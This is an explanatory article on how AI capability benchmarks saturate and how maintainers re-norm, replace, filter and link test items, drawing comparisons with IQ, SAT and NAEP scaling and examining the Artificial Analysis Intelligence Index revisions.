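# Re-norming AI benchmarks: keeping capability tests sensitive and comparable across model generations

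## How benchmarks lose sensitivity and what re-norming does

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks that researchers give to AI models to measure what the models can do. Each task is called an item, and the score is usually the percentage of items a model gets right. MATH-500, for example, has 500 mathematics problems, so a model that solves 300 of them scores 60%. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose between products, and regulators use them as evidence.

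Scores on a benchmark tend to climb until the strongest models are all near its effective ceiling and the benchmark no longer separates them. This is called saturation. When the problems behind MATH-500 appeared in March 2021, the best result their creators reported was 6.9%, from GPT-2. The five best scores listed in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), all from 2025 models, range from 98.2% to 99.2%, a difference of five problems.

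Benchmark maintainers try to restore sensitivity, a benchmark's ability to show a real difference between two models, by replacing questions, generating new ones, resetting the scale, or statistically linking old and new versions. These changes put comparability at risk. Scores are comparable if the same score represents the same ability regardless of when the model was tested or which version was used.

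### Why easy items carry little information

Specialists in human testing describe the relation between a test-taker and an item with a logistic curve. If θ stands for the test-taker's ability and b for the item's difficulty, the probability p of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The slope a, also called discrimination, sets how sharply success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. As ability rises above difficulty, p approaches 1 and the curve flattens. Georg Rasch proposed a version in 1960 with one number for each person's ability and one for each item's difficulty, according to Moses's *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (2025), a handbook chapter on test scales. Other versions give every item its own slope. Together, these versions are called item response theory (IRT), and researchers now fit them to AI models as well as to people.

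An item's information is a measure of how far one answer narrows down the ability of whoever gave it. At any point on the curve, p rises by a × p(1 − p) for each unit of ability, while a single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of p(1 − p). Square the rate of rise, divide by the variance, and the result is

information = a² × p(1 − p)

For items with the same slope, information is proportional to the model's chance of solving the item times its chance of failing. An item the model solves half the time gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while one it solves 98% of the time gives 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, about one thirteenth as much. Information adds up across items, so 500 items at 98% provide about as much as 39 items at 50%.

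The same loss shows up in the scores. Suppose every item has a slope of 1 and two models differ by one unit of ability. On 500 items that the weaker model solves half the time, the stronger model solves 73%. Its lead is about 115 items, nearly eight times the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the chance variation in it). On 500 items that the weaker model solves 98% of the time, the stronger model solves 99.3%. The same gap in ability now produces a lead of about six items, or 1.7 standard errors, which would fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

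Items that are far too hard also barely distinguish between models, because p(1 − p) is as small at a 2% success rate as at 98%. A benchmark is therefore sensitive only within a range of ability, and successive generations of models move through that range.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, so a benchmark on which models score 98% may still contain a few items that distinguish between them. But some of the items that models still fail are faulty. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, where OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. Such items don't distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, and they keep the highest achievable score below 100%.

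Benchmarks can also saturate through contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data. Contamination raises p without any gain in the ability the test was meant to measure. Akhtar and colleagues review an analysis which found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. In another study they cite, researchers blanked out parts of real test questions, and GPT-4 and Claude restored them far more often than models new to the questions should. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, a study of reasoning tests across models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, likewise attributes saturation to both better models and probable leakage into training data. Contamination makes items easier, which lowers their information. It also changes what a correct answer is evidence of, so scores can stop being comparable even when the benchmark's text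 stays the same.

### How many benchmarks have saturated

Akhtar and colleagues measured how common saturation is and which benchmark features are associated with it. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added widely cited ones and some from under-represented categories, such as multilingual tests, for a total of 60. Twenty-three researchers annotated the set, and the analysis uses 14 properties, including age, citations, number of items, answer format, languages, method of construction, public availability and known faults.

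They define a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If the top models bunch together without having reached a ceiling, they call this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a case where this happened. The definition doesn't include human-level performance, since models can surpass it and still differ measurably from one another.

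To put a number on saturation, the authors take the highest score on a benchmark, s₁, and the fifth highest, s₅, and divide the gap by an estimate of its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, with SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

where n is the number of items. The saturation index is e^(−R²). It lies near 1 when the gap is small beside the noise and near 0 when the gap is large. For MATH-500 the gap is 0.010 and the standard error 0.034, so R is 0.30 and the index 0.92. At the other end, the top five models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, were 11.4 points apart, which gave an index of 0.22.

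By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks (48%) had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The leaderboards featured models from 2025, so the count reflects the state of the field that year.

The 48% figure is sensitive to how the saturation index is calculated. An ordinary standard error would divide by n, but this one divides by the square root of n. The paper uses the square root because its benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors and hardly ever count as saturated. With n itself in the formula, the index for MATH-500 is 0.14, which is in the paper's "low" band. In the paper's own checks, changing the root, or using the top three models instead of the top five, leaves the ranking of benchmarks largely intact (correlations of 0.88 to 0.92), but only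 18% to 48% of benchmarks stay in the same band.

The index also doesn't test whether scores are near a benchmark's ceiling, because it uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly refresh its questions to limit contamination, had an index of 0.99 with top scores of only about 79%. The paper classes this as stagnation. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore spread models out again.

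The table sets out what the authors found for the main properties.

| Property | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Released within 24 months; more than 60 months old | 42.9% saturated against 54.5% |
| Number of items | Smaller and larger tests | Larger tests less saturated |
| Construction | Experts; crowdworkers; synthetic items | Expert-made tests less saturated at similar ages |
| Access to items | 56 public; 4 private | No meaningful difference |
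| Answer format | 28 closed; 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Templates | 14 templated; 46 not | No significant difference |
| Language | 44 English-only; 16 multilingual | English-only more saturated, but also older (48.9 months against 32.9) |
| Popularity | Citations; appearances in developers' reports | No significant association after allowing for age |
| Known faults | 40 with; 20 without | Faulty tests more saturated, but also older (51.5 months against 30.9) |

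Akhtar and colleagues put the most emphasis on age. The trend with age alone is weak. The mean index rises from 0.51 to 0.52 to 0.60 across three age groups, and the increase is not statistically significant. But in a regression that includes the other properties, age has one of the two most consistent effects. They suggest that developers keep optimising against a stable target, but say they cannot identify the cause from their data.

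Test size is the other consistent factor, but partly because the number of items enters the formula for the index, so a larger test gets a lower index even when the scores are identical. The advice to write longer tests still holds, since more items measure a given gap more precisely, but the correlation is weak evidence that test size has any other effect.

The evidence that expert curation helps benchmarks resist saturation comes from comparisons of benchmarks of similar age, and from a few benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, that remained unsaturated in the study's data after years of use. Crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so age may still explain some of the difference in saturation.

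The study rejected its hypothesis that private benchmarks last longer, a result that contradicts the common advice to hide test items to prevent contamination. However, it included only four private benchmarks, and a sample that small could miss a large protective effect. It is safer to conclude that secrecy does not guarantee that a benchmark will last. A plausible reason is that developers who know a test's format and subject matter can train models for it without seeing any items.

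Near-perfect scores on a valid benchmark with sound items may simply mean that models have mastered the task, so saturation is not a fault in itself. Akhtar and Reuel consider it harmful when the benchmark has known flaws, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability has been answered. Regulations that list specific benchmarks are especially vulnerable, since officials often cannot update the lists as fast as the benchmarks saturate.

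### Norming and re-norming in human tests

Human testing ran into the same difficulty decades earlier. A raw score of 44 correct answers means little on its own. Norming gives it a meaning by relating it to the scores of a reference group. IQ tests do this with a standard score:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − m) / s

Here x is a person's raw score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of raw scores in the reference group. The average member of that group gets 100, and about two thirds score between 85 and 115.

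Reference groups go out of date. Performance on intelligence tests rose across the industrialised world through the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. In the United States, the rate was about three IQ points a decade. Suppose a publisher norms a test on a group with a mean of 40 correct answers and a standard deviation of 10. At that rate, the average person gains six IQ points in 20 years, which is 0.4 of a standard deviation, or four answers. The average person then gets 44 answers right, which is an IQ of 106 under the old norms. If the publisher re-norms the test on a fresh reference group, 44 correct answers become an IQ of 100.

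Re-norming resets the relation between raw scores and their meaning, using a newer reference group or newer items. The publishers of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a widely used test, released re-normed versions in 1974, 1991, 2003 and 2014. Re-norming keeps the current average at 100, but it also hides any rise in performance since the previous version. Researchers can measure that rise only by giving the same people both an old version and a new one. By one estimate, the average American of 1932 would have scored 80 on the norms of 1997. Researchers still disagree about what the rise means, partly because it was uneven. Scores on abstract visual puzzles rose a great deal, while scores on vocabulary and arithmetic changed far less, so the total score mixes skills that changed at different speeds.

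The SAT, the American college admission test, shows the problems with re-norming too often and with waiting too long. From 1926 to 1939 its makers reset the average to 500 at every sitting, as Dorans recounts in *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions* (2002), so scores from different years were not comparable. Once there were two sittings a year, the practice also penalised candidates who took the test with a stronger group. In the early 1940s the makers began using shared questions to link new editions to old ones, and for more than 50 years the scale was defined by the results of 10,654 people who took the test in April 1941.

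Those people were mostly applicants to Ivy League and other prestigious eastern colleges. By 1990 a much broader population was taking the test, and the average scores were 422 in verbal and 475 in mathematics. Education Week (1994) reported that many students took any score below 500 to mean they were not college material. Many also thought that a 450 in each section meant they ranked equally well in both, when 450 was above average in verbal and below average in mathematics.

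The scale also no longer worked well at the top. On many new verbal editions, a perfect paper corresponded to only 760, 770 or 780 points, but the rules required a score of 800. Omitting a single question out of 85 could therefore lower a student's score by 30 or 40 points.

In April 1995 the College Board, which runs the SAT, replaced the test's 1941 reference group with 1,052,000 students who had graduated from high school in 1990. The new group's median scores on the old scale, 420 in verbal and 470 in mathematics, both became 500. The new scale never reversed the order of two students who had taken the same edition, and the questions were as hard as before, but critics accused the Board of dumbing down the test. Conversion tables let users continue their trend data. Dorans, who defends the change, acknowledges that it was disruptive and that people who followed long-run trends had to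 rethink some of their premises. A 1961 review led by S. S. Wilks had recommended keeping the old scale, holding it as steady as possible, and publishing better information about test takers. In Dorans's paraphrase, the reasons were that any reference population eventually loses its meaning and that users resent every replacement.

The SAT is a limited model for AI benchmarks because recentering scores on a new reference group only changes their labels. It doesn't make easy questions more informative, so two models at 98% would be just as hard to tell apart after recentering as before. Restoring an AI benchmark's sensitivity usually requires new items.

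The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a United States survey of what schoolchildren know, instead runs two tests. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (Shepard, 2022) explains that the survey has to follow changes in what schools teach to detect what pupils are newly learning, yet "to measure change, assessments must stay the same". The long-term trend series, which dates from the 1970s, tracks progress over long periods, while main NAEP, which dates from the early 1990s, follows current curricula. According to NAEP's *Scores for 9-year-olds improved in reading and mathematics in 2025*, results from the two cannot be directly compared, because the questions and their difficulty differ and because one series samples pupils by age and the other by grade. The long-term series allows comparisons across decades. For example, the average reading score of 13-year-olds in 2025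 did not differ significantly from that of 1971.

Running both series has also shown what a stable test misses. In a 2006 study, content experts classed 70% of the long-term items in grade 8 mathematics as simple recall, compared with 42% in main NAEP. Over the nearly 20 years after 1990, main NAEP recorded steeper gains in mathematics than the long-term series, especially in grade 4. The reading trends did not differ, even though main NAEP's reading items were also more demanding. Shepard argues that the newer mathematics test had more room to register growth, and that nobody could have detected these gains with the older series alone. The American Institutes for Research's *NAEP Trends*, summarizing the same comparison, instead emphasizes that the two series produced highly similar results, with differences only in elementary and middle school mathematics. Both descriptions fit the data,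 because the stable test registered most of the change but missed part of it in mathematics.

A test's mix of topics also affects its scores. In 2019 Enis Dogan recalculated the 2017 grade 4 mathematics results of nine city districts, giving each topic the weight it had in the district's own state test. All nine averages rose, by between 1.1 and 4.6 points, even though the pupils' answers were the same.

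### Linking two versions

Re-norming sets what a score will mean from then on. Linking estimates the function that converts scores on one version of a test into scores on another. Either can be done without the other. Between the 1940s and 1995, the SAT's makers linked every new edition to the existing scale without re-norming the test. In 1995 they re-normed it and also published a conversion.

Linking two versions requires something they share, called an anchor. Moses describes several designs, two of which matter most for AI.

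In a common-person design, the same test-takers, here AI models, take both the old and new versions of a test. Suppose three models have abilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale and −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on the new one. Each ability estimate is 1.5 lower on the new scale, so a later model that takes only the new version and has an ability of 2 would have an ability of 3.5 on the old scale. When testing the same people twice is impractical, random samples from one population can each take one version. When NAEP redesigned its long-term assessment in 2004, it gave the original and revised formats in the same year so that the trend line could continue.

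In a common-item design, different test-takers take the two versions, but some items appear in both. Suppose researchers calibrate three shared items on a group of older models, set the group's average ability to zero, and find difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. They do the same with a group of newer models and find −2.5, −1.5 and −0.5. The items are the same, so the newer group must be 1.5 units more able, and adding 1.5 to every value from the new calibration puts them on the old scale.

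Contamination can distort this second calculation. If the hardest shared item has leaked into training data, its difficulty for the newer models might drop to −3.5 when it should be −0.5. The average shift then becomes 2.5, which overestimates the newer models' ability by one unit.

Common-person designs are unusually easy to run with AI models. A researcher can run an old model on a new test years later if the model is still available, and fatigue or practice from the first test does not affect its score. But neither version can be much too easy or too hard for the models used, because a model that scores 99% on the old test and 1% on the new one provides almost no information about either.

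Every link also assumes that the two versions measure the same ability. The SAT's makers violated this assumption in June 1940, when they placed a mathematics paper on the verbal section's scale for lack of anything better. Dorans notes that such links depend on who takes the tests, as separate analyses of male and female students have shown. A conversion between tests of different abilities can be correct for one population and wrong for another. Links between benchmarks also have statistical error.

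### Comparability against sensitivity

If a benchmark's items stay the same, its scores stay on a single scale, but as models improve, p moves towards 1 and the items carry less and less information. Leaked items also make scores less comparable, even when the items don't change. Using harder items brings p back towards one half, but 60% on the new version and 60% on the old one then represent different abilities. Linking can restore comparability only to the extent that the old and new items draw on the same ability. Shepard's proposal for NAEP is a compromise that uses small, frequent revisions to keep neighbouring years comparable and accepts weaker comparisons across decades.

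Benchmark developers use five main approaches to keep tests sensitive and comparable. The first is to replace the questions and reset the scale. The second is to score models relative to reference models, whose results fix points on the scale or whose failures determine which items stay in the test. The third is to use programs or models to generate new items to a specification, so that developers can raise the difficulty as models improve. The fourth is to use statistical models, which can maintain one continuous scale while the tests change. The fifth is to measure tasks by how long they take people to complete, which gives the scale a unit that does not depend on any AI model.

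## Replacing questions and resetting the scale

The most direct remedy for saturation is to drop the questions that strong models reliably answer correctly, add harder ones and reset the scale. Old scores are then no longer comparable with new ones. Maintainers who work this way accept that loss because buyers have to choose between the models on sale now, and a test on which they all score 95% doesn't help with that choice.

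Sales data suggest that older models matter little to many buyers. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from most major companies. Among versions that ranked in the top tenth for capability at release, the median version lost half its share of the market's revenue in the twelve weeks after its launch period, and 96% in a year. Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the share these versions lost. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one string in their code, so large companies with negotiated contracts probably move more slowly. But for customers like OpenRouter's, the useful comparison is between models released within a few months of each other.

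Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, make the case for replacement formally. They write an item's power to separate the strongest models as

discriminating power = φ(b − c) × (1 − z)

Here b is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the strongest models, and z, between 0 and 1, is the item's exposure to contamination or to training aimed at the test. The function φ is highest when b equals c, much as p(1 − p) is highest when a model solves half the items. Maintainers therefore need to add harder items as c rises.

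Replacing questions also gets more expensive in this model. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing an item rises at an increasing rate with its difficulty, because few experts can write the hardest ones. Their evidence that such experts are scarce comes from micro1, a vendor with a commercial interest in the result. The assumption is plausible but should be tested on independent data.

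### Dynabench, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench

Dynabench, which Douwe Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, made replacing questions a continuous process. Contributors to a website wrote questions meant to make a current model answer wrongly, and other people checked that the questions had sound answers. Researchers could then train a stronger model for the next round. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, later took over the platform. The paper's criticism of static benchmarks is still current, and Marro (2026) cites it, but the rounds did not become a standard measure of the strongest models.

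LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, both from 2024, replace questions mainly to limit contamination. LiveBench draws on recently published material. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each appeared, so researchers can score a model using only problems published after its training data ended.

Neither design ensures that questions get harder as fast as models improve. Contest sites write their problems for human contestants, whose ability changes little from year to year. On LiveBench, as the previous section noted, the leading models had similar scores, well below a perfect score. Artificial Analysis dropped LiveCodeBench from its Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking, in January 2026 and no longer reports results for the benchmark.

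### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis is a benchmarking company that runs most widely available models through a common set of tests. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of the results. The version history in the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* has fourteen entries between January 2024 and November 2026, the first covering versions 1.0 to 1.3. The table lists the later versions that changed the mix of tests most.

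| Version | Start | Main tests removed | Main tests added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | August 2025 | MATH-500; AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | AIME 2025; IFBench (following instructions) |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | None listed | Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line work); τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service) |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice knowledge); AIME 2025; LiveCodeBench | GDPval-AA (professional work); AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge); CritPt (research physics) |
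| 4.1 | June 2026 | Terminal-Bench Hard; τ²-Bench Telecom; IFBench | Terminal-Bench 2.1; τ³-Banking (customer service) |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | GPQA Diamond (scientific reasoning) | AA-Briefcase (long office projects); GDP.pdf (long documents) |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1; τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0; AutomationBench-AA (business software) |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam; CritPt; GDPval-AA; SciCode (scientific programming); AA-LCR (long documents) | HLE-Diamond; CritPt v2 hard subset; FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software); Terminal-Bench-Science |

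Some tests lasted only a few months. Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking joined the Index in June 2026 and left in September. None of the three tests that joined in January was still there in its original form by the end of October. All nine tests in version 5 had entered the Index in their present form since the start of September.

Top models scored 50 or below on version 4.0, after reaching 73 on the previous version, according to VentureBeat. The models had not changed, but the company had removed tests that the leading models already did very well on and added much harder ones, including CritPt, on which the best model then scored 11.5%. In an average of ten equally weighted tests, replacing a test on which a model scores 95% with one on which it scores 11.5% lowers the average by more than eight points.

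Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 of the Index on 4 September as an interim release, because it judged that models were improving too quickly to wait for version 5. It had been building parts of version 5 for months and had deliberately held back updates while several companies launched major models. The delay kept launches comparable, since a reset between two of them would have put the new models on different scales. The delay also left saturated material in the Index, including GPQA Diamond.

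Version 4.2 also doubled the weight of private, held-out tests from 20% to 40% of the Index, to make it harder for developers to train for them. Version 5 raised the share to 60%, including tests with public questions but private answers. Five tests make up that share: AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and AA-Omniscience at 15% each, CritPt at 10% and AutomationBench at 5%. The few private tests that Akhtar and colleagues studied were no less saturated than public ones, but secrecy can still keep answers out of training data.

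There is some evidence that version 5 separates models better. Many models can run at several effort settings, which control how much computation they spend on a task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest settings grew from 20 points in version 4.3 to 29 in version 5, and that GPT-6.1 Sol's gap doubled from 10 to 20. The models are the same in both versions, so the wider gaps come from the tests.

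A wider gap helps only if random error has not grown with it. VentureBeat reports that the company estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than one point either way for version 4.0. If version 5 has similar error, the new gaps are far larger than chance would produce. The top two models, Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57, are still too close to rank reliably.

### What happens to old scores

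Zhang and colleagues needed a measure of capability that ran from 2024 to 2026, which the Index could not provide directly. They compared the same models' scores before and after each re-basing, a change that shifts the whole scale. The median ratio of new score to old ranged from 0.56 to 0.88, which would lower a score of 60 to between about 34 and 53. Top scores fell from 73 to 50 at version 4.0, a ratio of 0.68, which is within that range. The researchers instead built their own scale from the results of the separate tests.

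Zhang and colleagues count three named versions of the Index since 2024 and at least five more re-basings under an unchanged name, while the official history has fourteen entries. The counts differ mainly because the researchers looked for sudden score shifts in roughly monthly copies of the leaderboard. They found shifts in September and October 2025 and in February, July and October 2026.

Those dates fit the official history if each change appeared in the next monthly copy. The first shift would then combine versions 2.1 and 2.2, the next three would be 3.0, 4.0 and 4.1, and the last would combine 4.2 and 4.3, since two releases in the same month show up as one shift. A revision such as 4.1.1, which mainly replaced the models that grade the answers, might not have changed scores enough to be detected. Version 5 came out on 27 October, probably too late to be the last of the five shifts.

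Dividing by the median ratio would not restore the old scores, because a reset can also change the order of models. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 and ranked below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. A day later, GPT-6 Astra ranked second on version 4.2 of the Index. In *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"* (장, 2026), the company's co-founder George Cameron called such changes natural, since models' capabilities keep changing and the Index has to be updated to match. The SAT's recentering, by contrast, did not change the order of students.

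Rankings change because the Index averages different abilities and no model leads on all of them, so anyone who replaces a test is choosing which abilities count. In version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 46% on FrontierCode and 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, while GPT-6 Astra scores 42% and 63%. Suppose the company moved FrontierCode's 15% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science. Claude Opus 5.5 would gain 0.15 × 13 = 1.95 points and GPT-6 Astra 0.15 × 21 = 3.15. GPT-6 Astra would gain 1.2 points more, which exceeds Claude Opus 5.5's published one-point lead, so it would probably move into first place.

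Resetting the scale is hardest on readers who follow trends. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 in early September but 57 in version 5, where the best score of any model was 58. A chart of published scores would make the strongest models seem to have got worse over the autumn.

Globaia, whose chart tracks competition between AI companies since 2023, switched from the Intelligence Index to an index from the research group Epoch AI in November 2026. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index had re-scored only the newest models, so the chart could no longer go back to 2023. Running older models on the new tests would have filled only part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues found that developers typically stop serving a version after about sixteen months, and outsiders cannot run a closed model after that. Models that remain available may also be too weak for the new tests. Most of the open-weight models (those anyone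 can download) that Artificial Analysis tried on Terminal-Bench-Science scored under 10%, so even older models would probably cluster near zero.

The stakes of a reset are higher when official decisions are involved. In South Korea, Motif Technologies had the highest Index score among the teams in a government programme to develop national AI models, but the programme eliminated it because it did worse in the assessments by experts and users. Version 4.2 came out during the argument that followed, and Cameron had to deny that the overhaul was a response to the case.

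Replacing questions does not always shift the scale this much. For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, the company cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed saturated and public questions, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Models scored two points lower on average, with a median difference of 0.6. In its methodology, the company still warns against comparing the two versions directly, but readers know the size of the change because the company ran models on both. With version 5, it also launched a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time.

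### Selecting items that current models fail

Maintainers often find harder questions by checking which ones current models get wrong. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave each candidate question to several leading models and sent it on to human reviewers only if the models failed it or, on multiple-choice questions, did worse than random guessing. Low scores at the launch of such a test are partly a result of this filter, which removes the questions that the leading models could answer.

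HLE-Diamond, the version now in the Intelligence Index, has 1,000 questions, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Its makers cleaned and revised the original questions with help from research communities. At the launch of version 5, the best model scored 68%. The two leading models both scored 78% on reasoning, but 58% and 50% on knowledge, so the knowledge half leaves more room for improvement and separates these two models better.

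Artificial Analysis applied the filter to an existing test, CritPt. Zhu, Inafuku and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, assembled research-level physics problems that had not appeared in print. By October 2026, seven frontier models could solve 30 of the 70 problems in the revised version on all five attempts. Artificial Analysis left those 30 out of the Index and kept the other 40 as a "hard subset", on which the best model scored 72%. That score can't be compared with January's 11.5%, because the problems had changed and models could now run code.

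Removing the 30 solved problems stretches the scale without adding information about the strongest models. On the hard subset, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%, a gap of 27 points, or about 11 problems. If both models also solve the other 30 every time, their scores on all 70 are about 84% and 69%. The same 11 problems now make a gap of 15 points, but the standard error of the gap shrinks in proportion, so the two models are as easy to tell apart on the full set as on the subset. The choice of set does affect the Index. At a weight of 10%, the gap contributes 2.7 points with the subset and only 1.5 with the full set.

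New questions add information, and the filter helps maintainers decide which candidates to keep. It also has two side effects, which worsen as the reference models get stronger.

### Chance failures by the reference models

Suppose two models each have an 80% chance of solving any item in a pool of 100. A maintainer gives the pool once to one of them, the reference model, and keeps only the items it fails, which number about 20. The reference model scores 0% on these items if the same answers are reused, while the other model scores about 80%. The whole difference comes from selection, because the reference model failed those items by bad luck and would solve about 16 of them on a second try.

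Strong models do fail in this erratic way. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when scoring required consistent success across repeated attempts and close variants of the same prompt. A one-attempt filter would keep some of these easy prompts as hard items.

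Maintainers can correct for bad luck in the reference model's score by running it again after selection and publishing only the new result. But this doesn't help when the reference model has weak spots that other models don't share. Suppose two models each always fail 20 of the 100 items, and only four of those items are the same. Both models score 80% on the full pool. On the 20 items the reference model fails, it scores 0% on every run, while the other model solves 16 and scores 80%. To reduce this bias, maintainers can draw reference models from several developers, or select items with one group of models and rank a different group.

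The rule behind the CritPt subset biases scores much less than a filter that keeps only failures. Artificial Analysis removed a problem only if seven models each solved it in all five attempts. If each model solves an easy problem 98% of the time, the chance of 35 successes in 35 attempts is 0.98³⁵, or 49%, so about half of such problems stay in the "hard" subset because at least one attempt failed. On those problems, the seven models' recorded failure rate averages about 4%, twice their true rate. If their published scores come from the same attempts, a model outside the group has an unearned advantage of about two percentage points on these problems, compared with 80 points in the one-attempt example.

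### Wrong answer keys

Keeping only the items a reference model fails also raises the share of faulty items. Suppose 5 items in a pool of 100 have wrong answer keys, and the model solves 80 of the 95 sound ones. It is marked wrong on all five faulty items because its correct answers do not match the keys. The maintainer therefore keeps 20 items, 15 sound and 5 faulty. The faulty share has risen from 5% to 25%, so a model that answers every question correctly can score only 75%.

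In general, if e is the share of faulty items in the pool and s is the share of sound items that the reference model solves, then

faulty share after filtering = e / [e + (1 − e)(1 − s)]

As s approaches 1, the faulty share does too. If a stronger model later solves 10 of the 15 remaining sound items and the maintainer filters again, the test has five sound items and five faulty ones. The formula assumes that a model never happens to match a wrong answer in the key. Such matches can occur, especially on multiple-choice questions, and they slightly reduce the concentration of faulty items.

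Hard tests can also start with a high error rate, because few people can check the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update to FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, addressed errors in 42% of them. Independent reviewers have also found problems in Humanity's Last Exam. Faulty grading has the same effect as a wrong answer key. In September, Artificial Analysis corrected a time limit in SciCode that had failed slow but correct programs. In November, it re-graded every model on CritPt v2 after the test's developers improved the grading, only weeks after the hard subset entered the Index.

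The best time to look for faulty items is after filtering, when there are fewer items to check and a larger share of them are faulty. In the example above, a reviewer who checks the 20 surviving items finds all five incorrect answer keys, while one who checks 20 random items from the original pool finds one on average. Humanity's Last Exam put questions that passed its filter through two stages of expert review. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the test's makers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, also describe a public review period for reporting errors. HLE-Diamond is a further round of this error checking.

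If several strong models from different developers agree on an answer that contradicts the answer key, an expert should review that item first. Their agreement alone does not justify changing the key, because the models may share a mistake.

Private tests make this checking harder, since outside experts cannot report a wrong answer key for a question they never see. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the items secret but making the procedures public and independently governed. Maintainers of a filtered test could disclose which reference models they used, how many attempts each had, and how many surviving items an expert checked and found faulty, without revealing a question.

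## Scoring models relative to reference models

Maintainers can use reference models to set the scale as well as to select the items. A score then expresses how a model compares with the reference models, for example how often its work beats theirs. Scores on a fixed set of questions can't exceed 100%, but a new model can always beat the current leader. Comparison with a familiar model also makes a score easier to interpret. A customer who already uses GPT-5.5 learns more from hearing that a rival's work beats GPT-5.5's in 64% of comparisons than that the rival scores 46% on an unfamiliar test.

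### Rescaling between two references

The simplest relative score places a model between two others. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company did this while training Beam, its first open-weight model, so that it could average results from many benchmarks:

normalised score = (s − f) / (h − f)

Here s is the model's raw score on a benchmark, f is the lower reference model's score, and h is the upper reference model's score. Reflection chose a lower reference that it wanted Beam to match or exceed, and a stronger upper reference that served as the current target. The lower reference gets 0 and the upper reference gets 1. Reflection doesn't cut off values outside that range, so a model that beats the upper reference scores more than 1.

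If a model scores 60 and the references score 40 and 80, its normalised score is (60 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.5. If the upper reference is replaced with a stronger one that scores 90, the normalised score falls to (60 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 0.4, although the model hasn't changed. Reflection replaced its upper references as development progressed, and it warns that aggregate scores are directly comparable only if they use the same set of references.

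On a single benchmark, anyone who knows the reference scores can undo the change by multiplying the new score by 50/40. Averages are harder to correct, because a new reference also changes how much each benchmark counts. Suppose the lower reference model scores 40 and the upper one scores 80 on each of two benchmarks. Model X scores 80 and 50, which gives relative scores of 1.0 and 0.25 and an average of 0.625. Model Y scores 60 and 68, which gives 0.5 and 0.7 and an average of 0.60. If the upper reference score on the first benchmark rises to 90, X's average falls to 0.525 and Y's to 0.55, so Y overtakes X.

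Like the SAT's recentering, this rescaling doesn't make a saturated benchmark more sensitive. It also doesn't remove the ceiling, since a perfect raw score of 100 becomes 1.5 with the first upper reference and 1.2 with the second. If the two references are close together, small raw differences become large rescaled ones. With references at 78 and 80, a difference of one raw point becomes 0.5.

*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) scores models by their gain over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose own score is fixed at 1.0. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has less than 0.10 left to gain on a task, the benchmark instead uses the plain difference between the two models' scores, limited to 0.10 in either direction.

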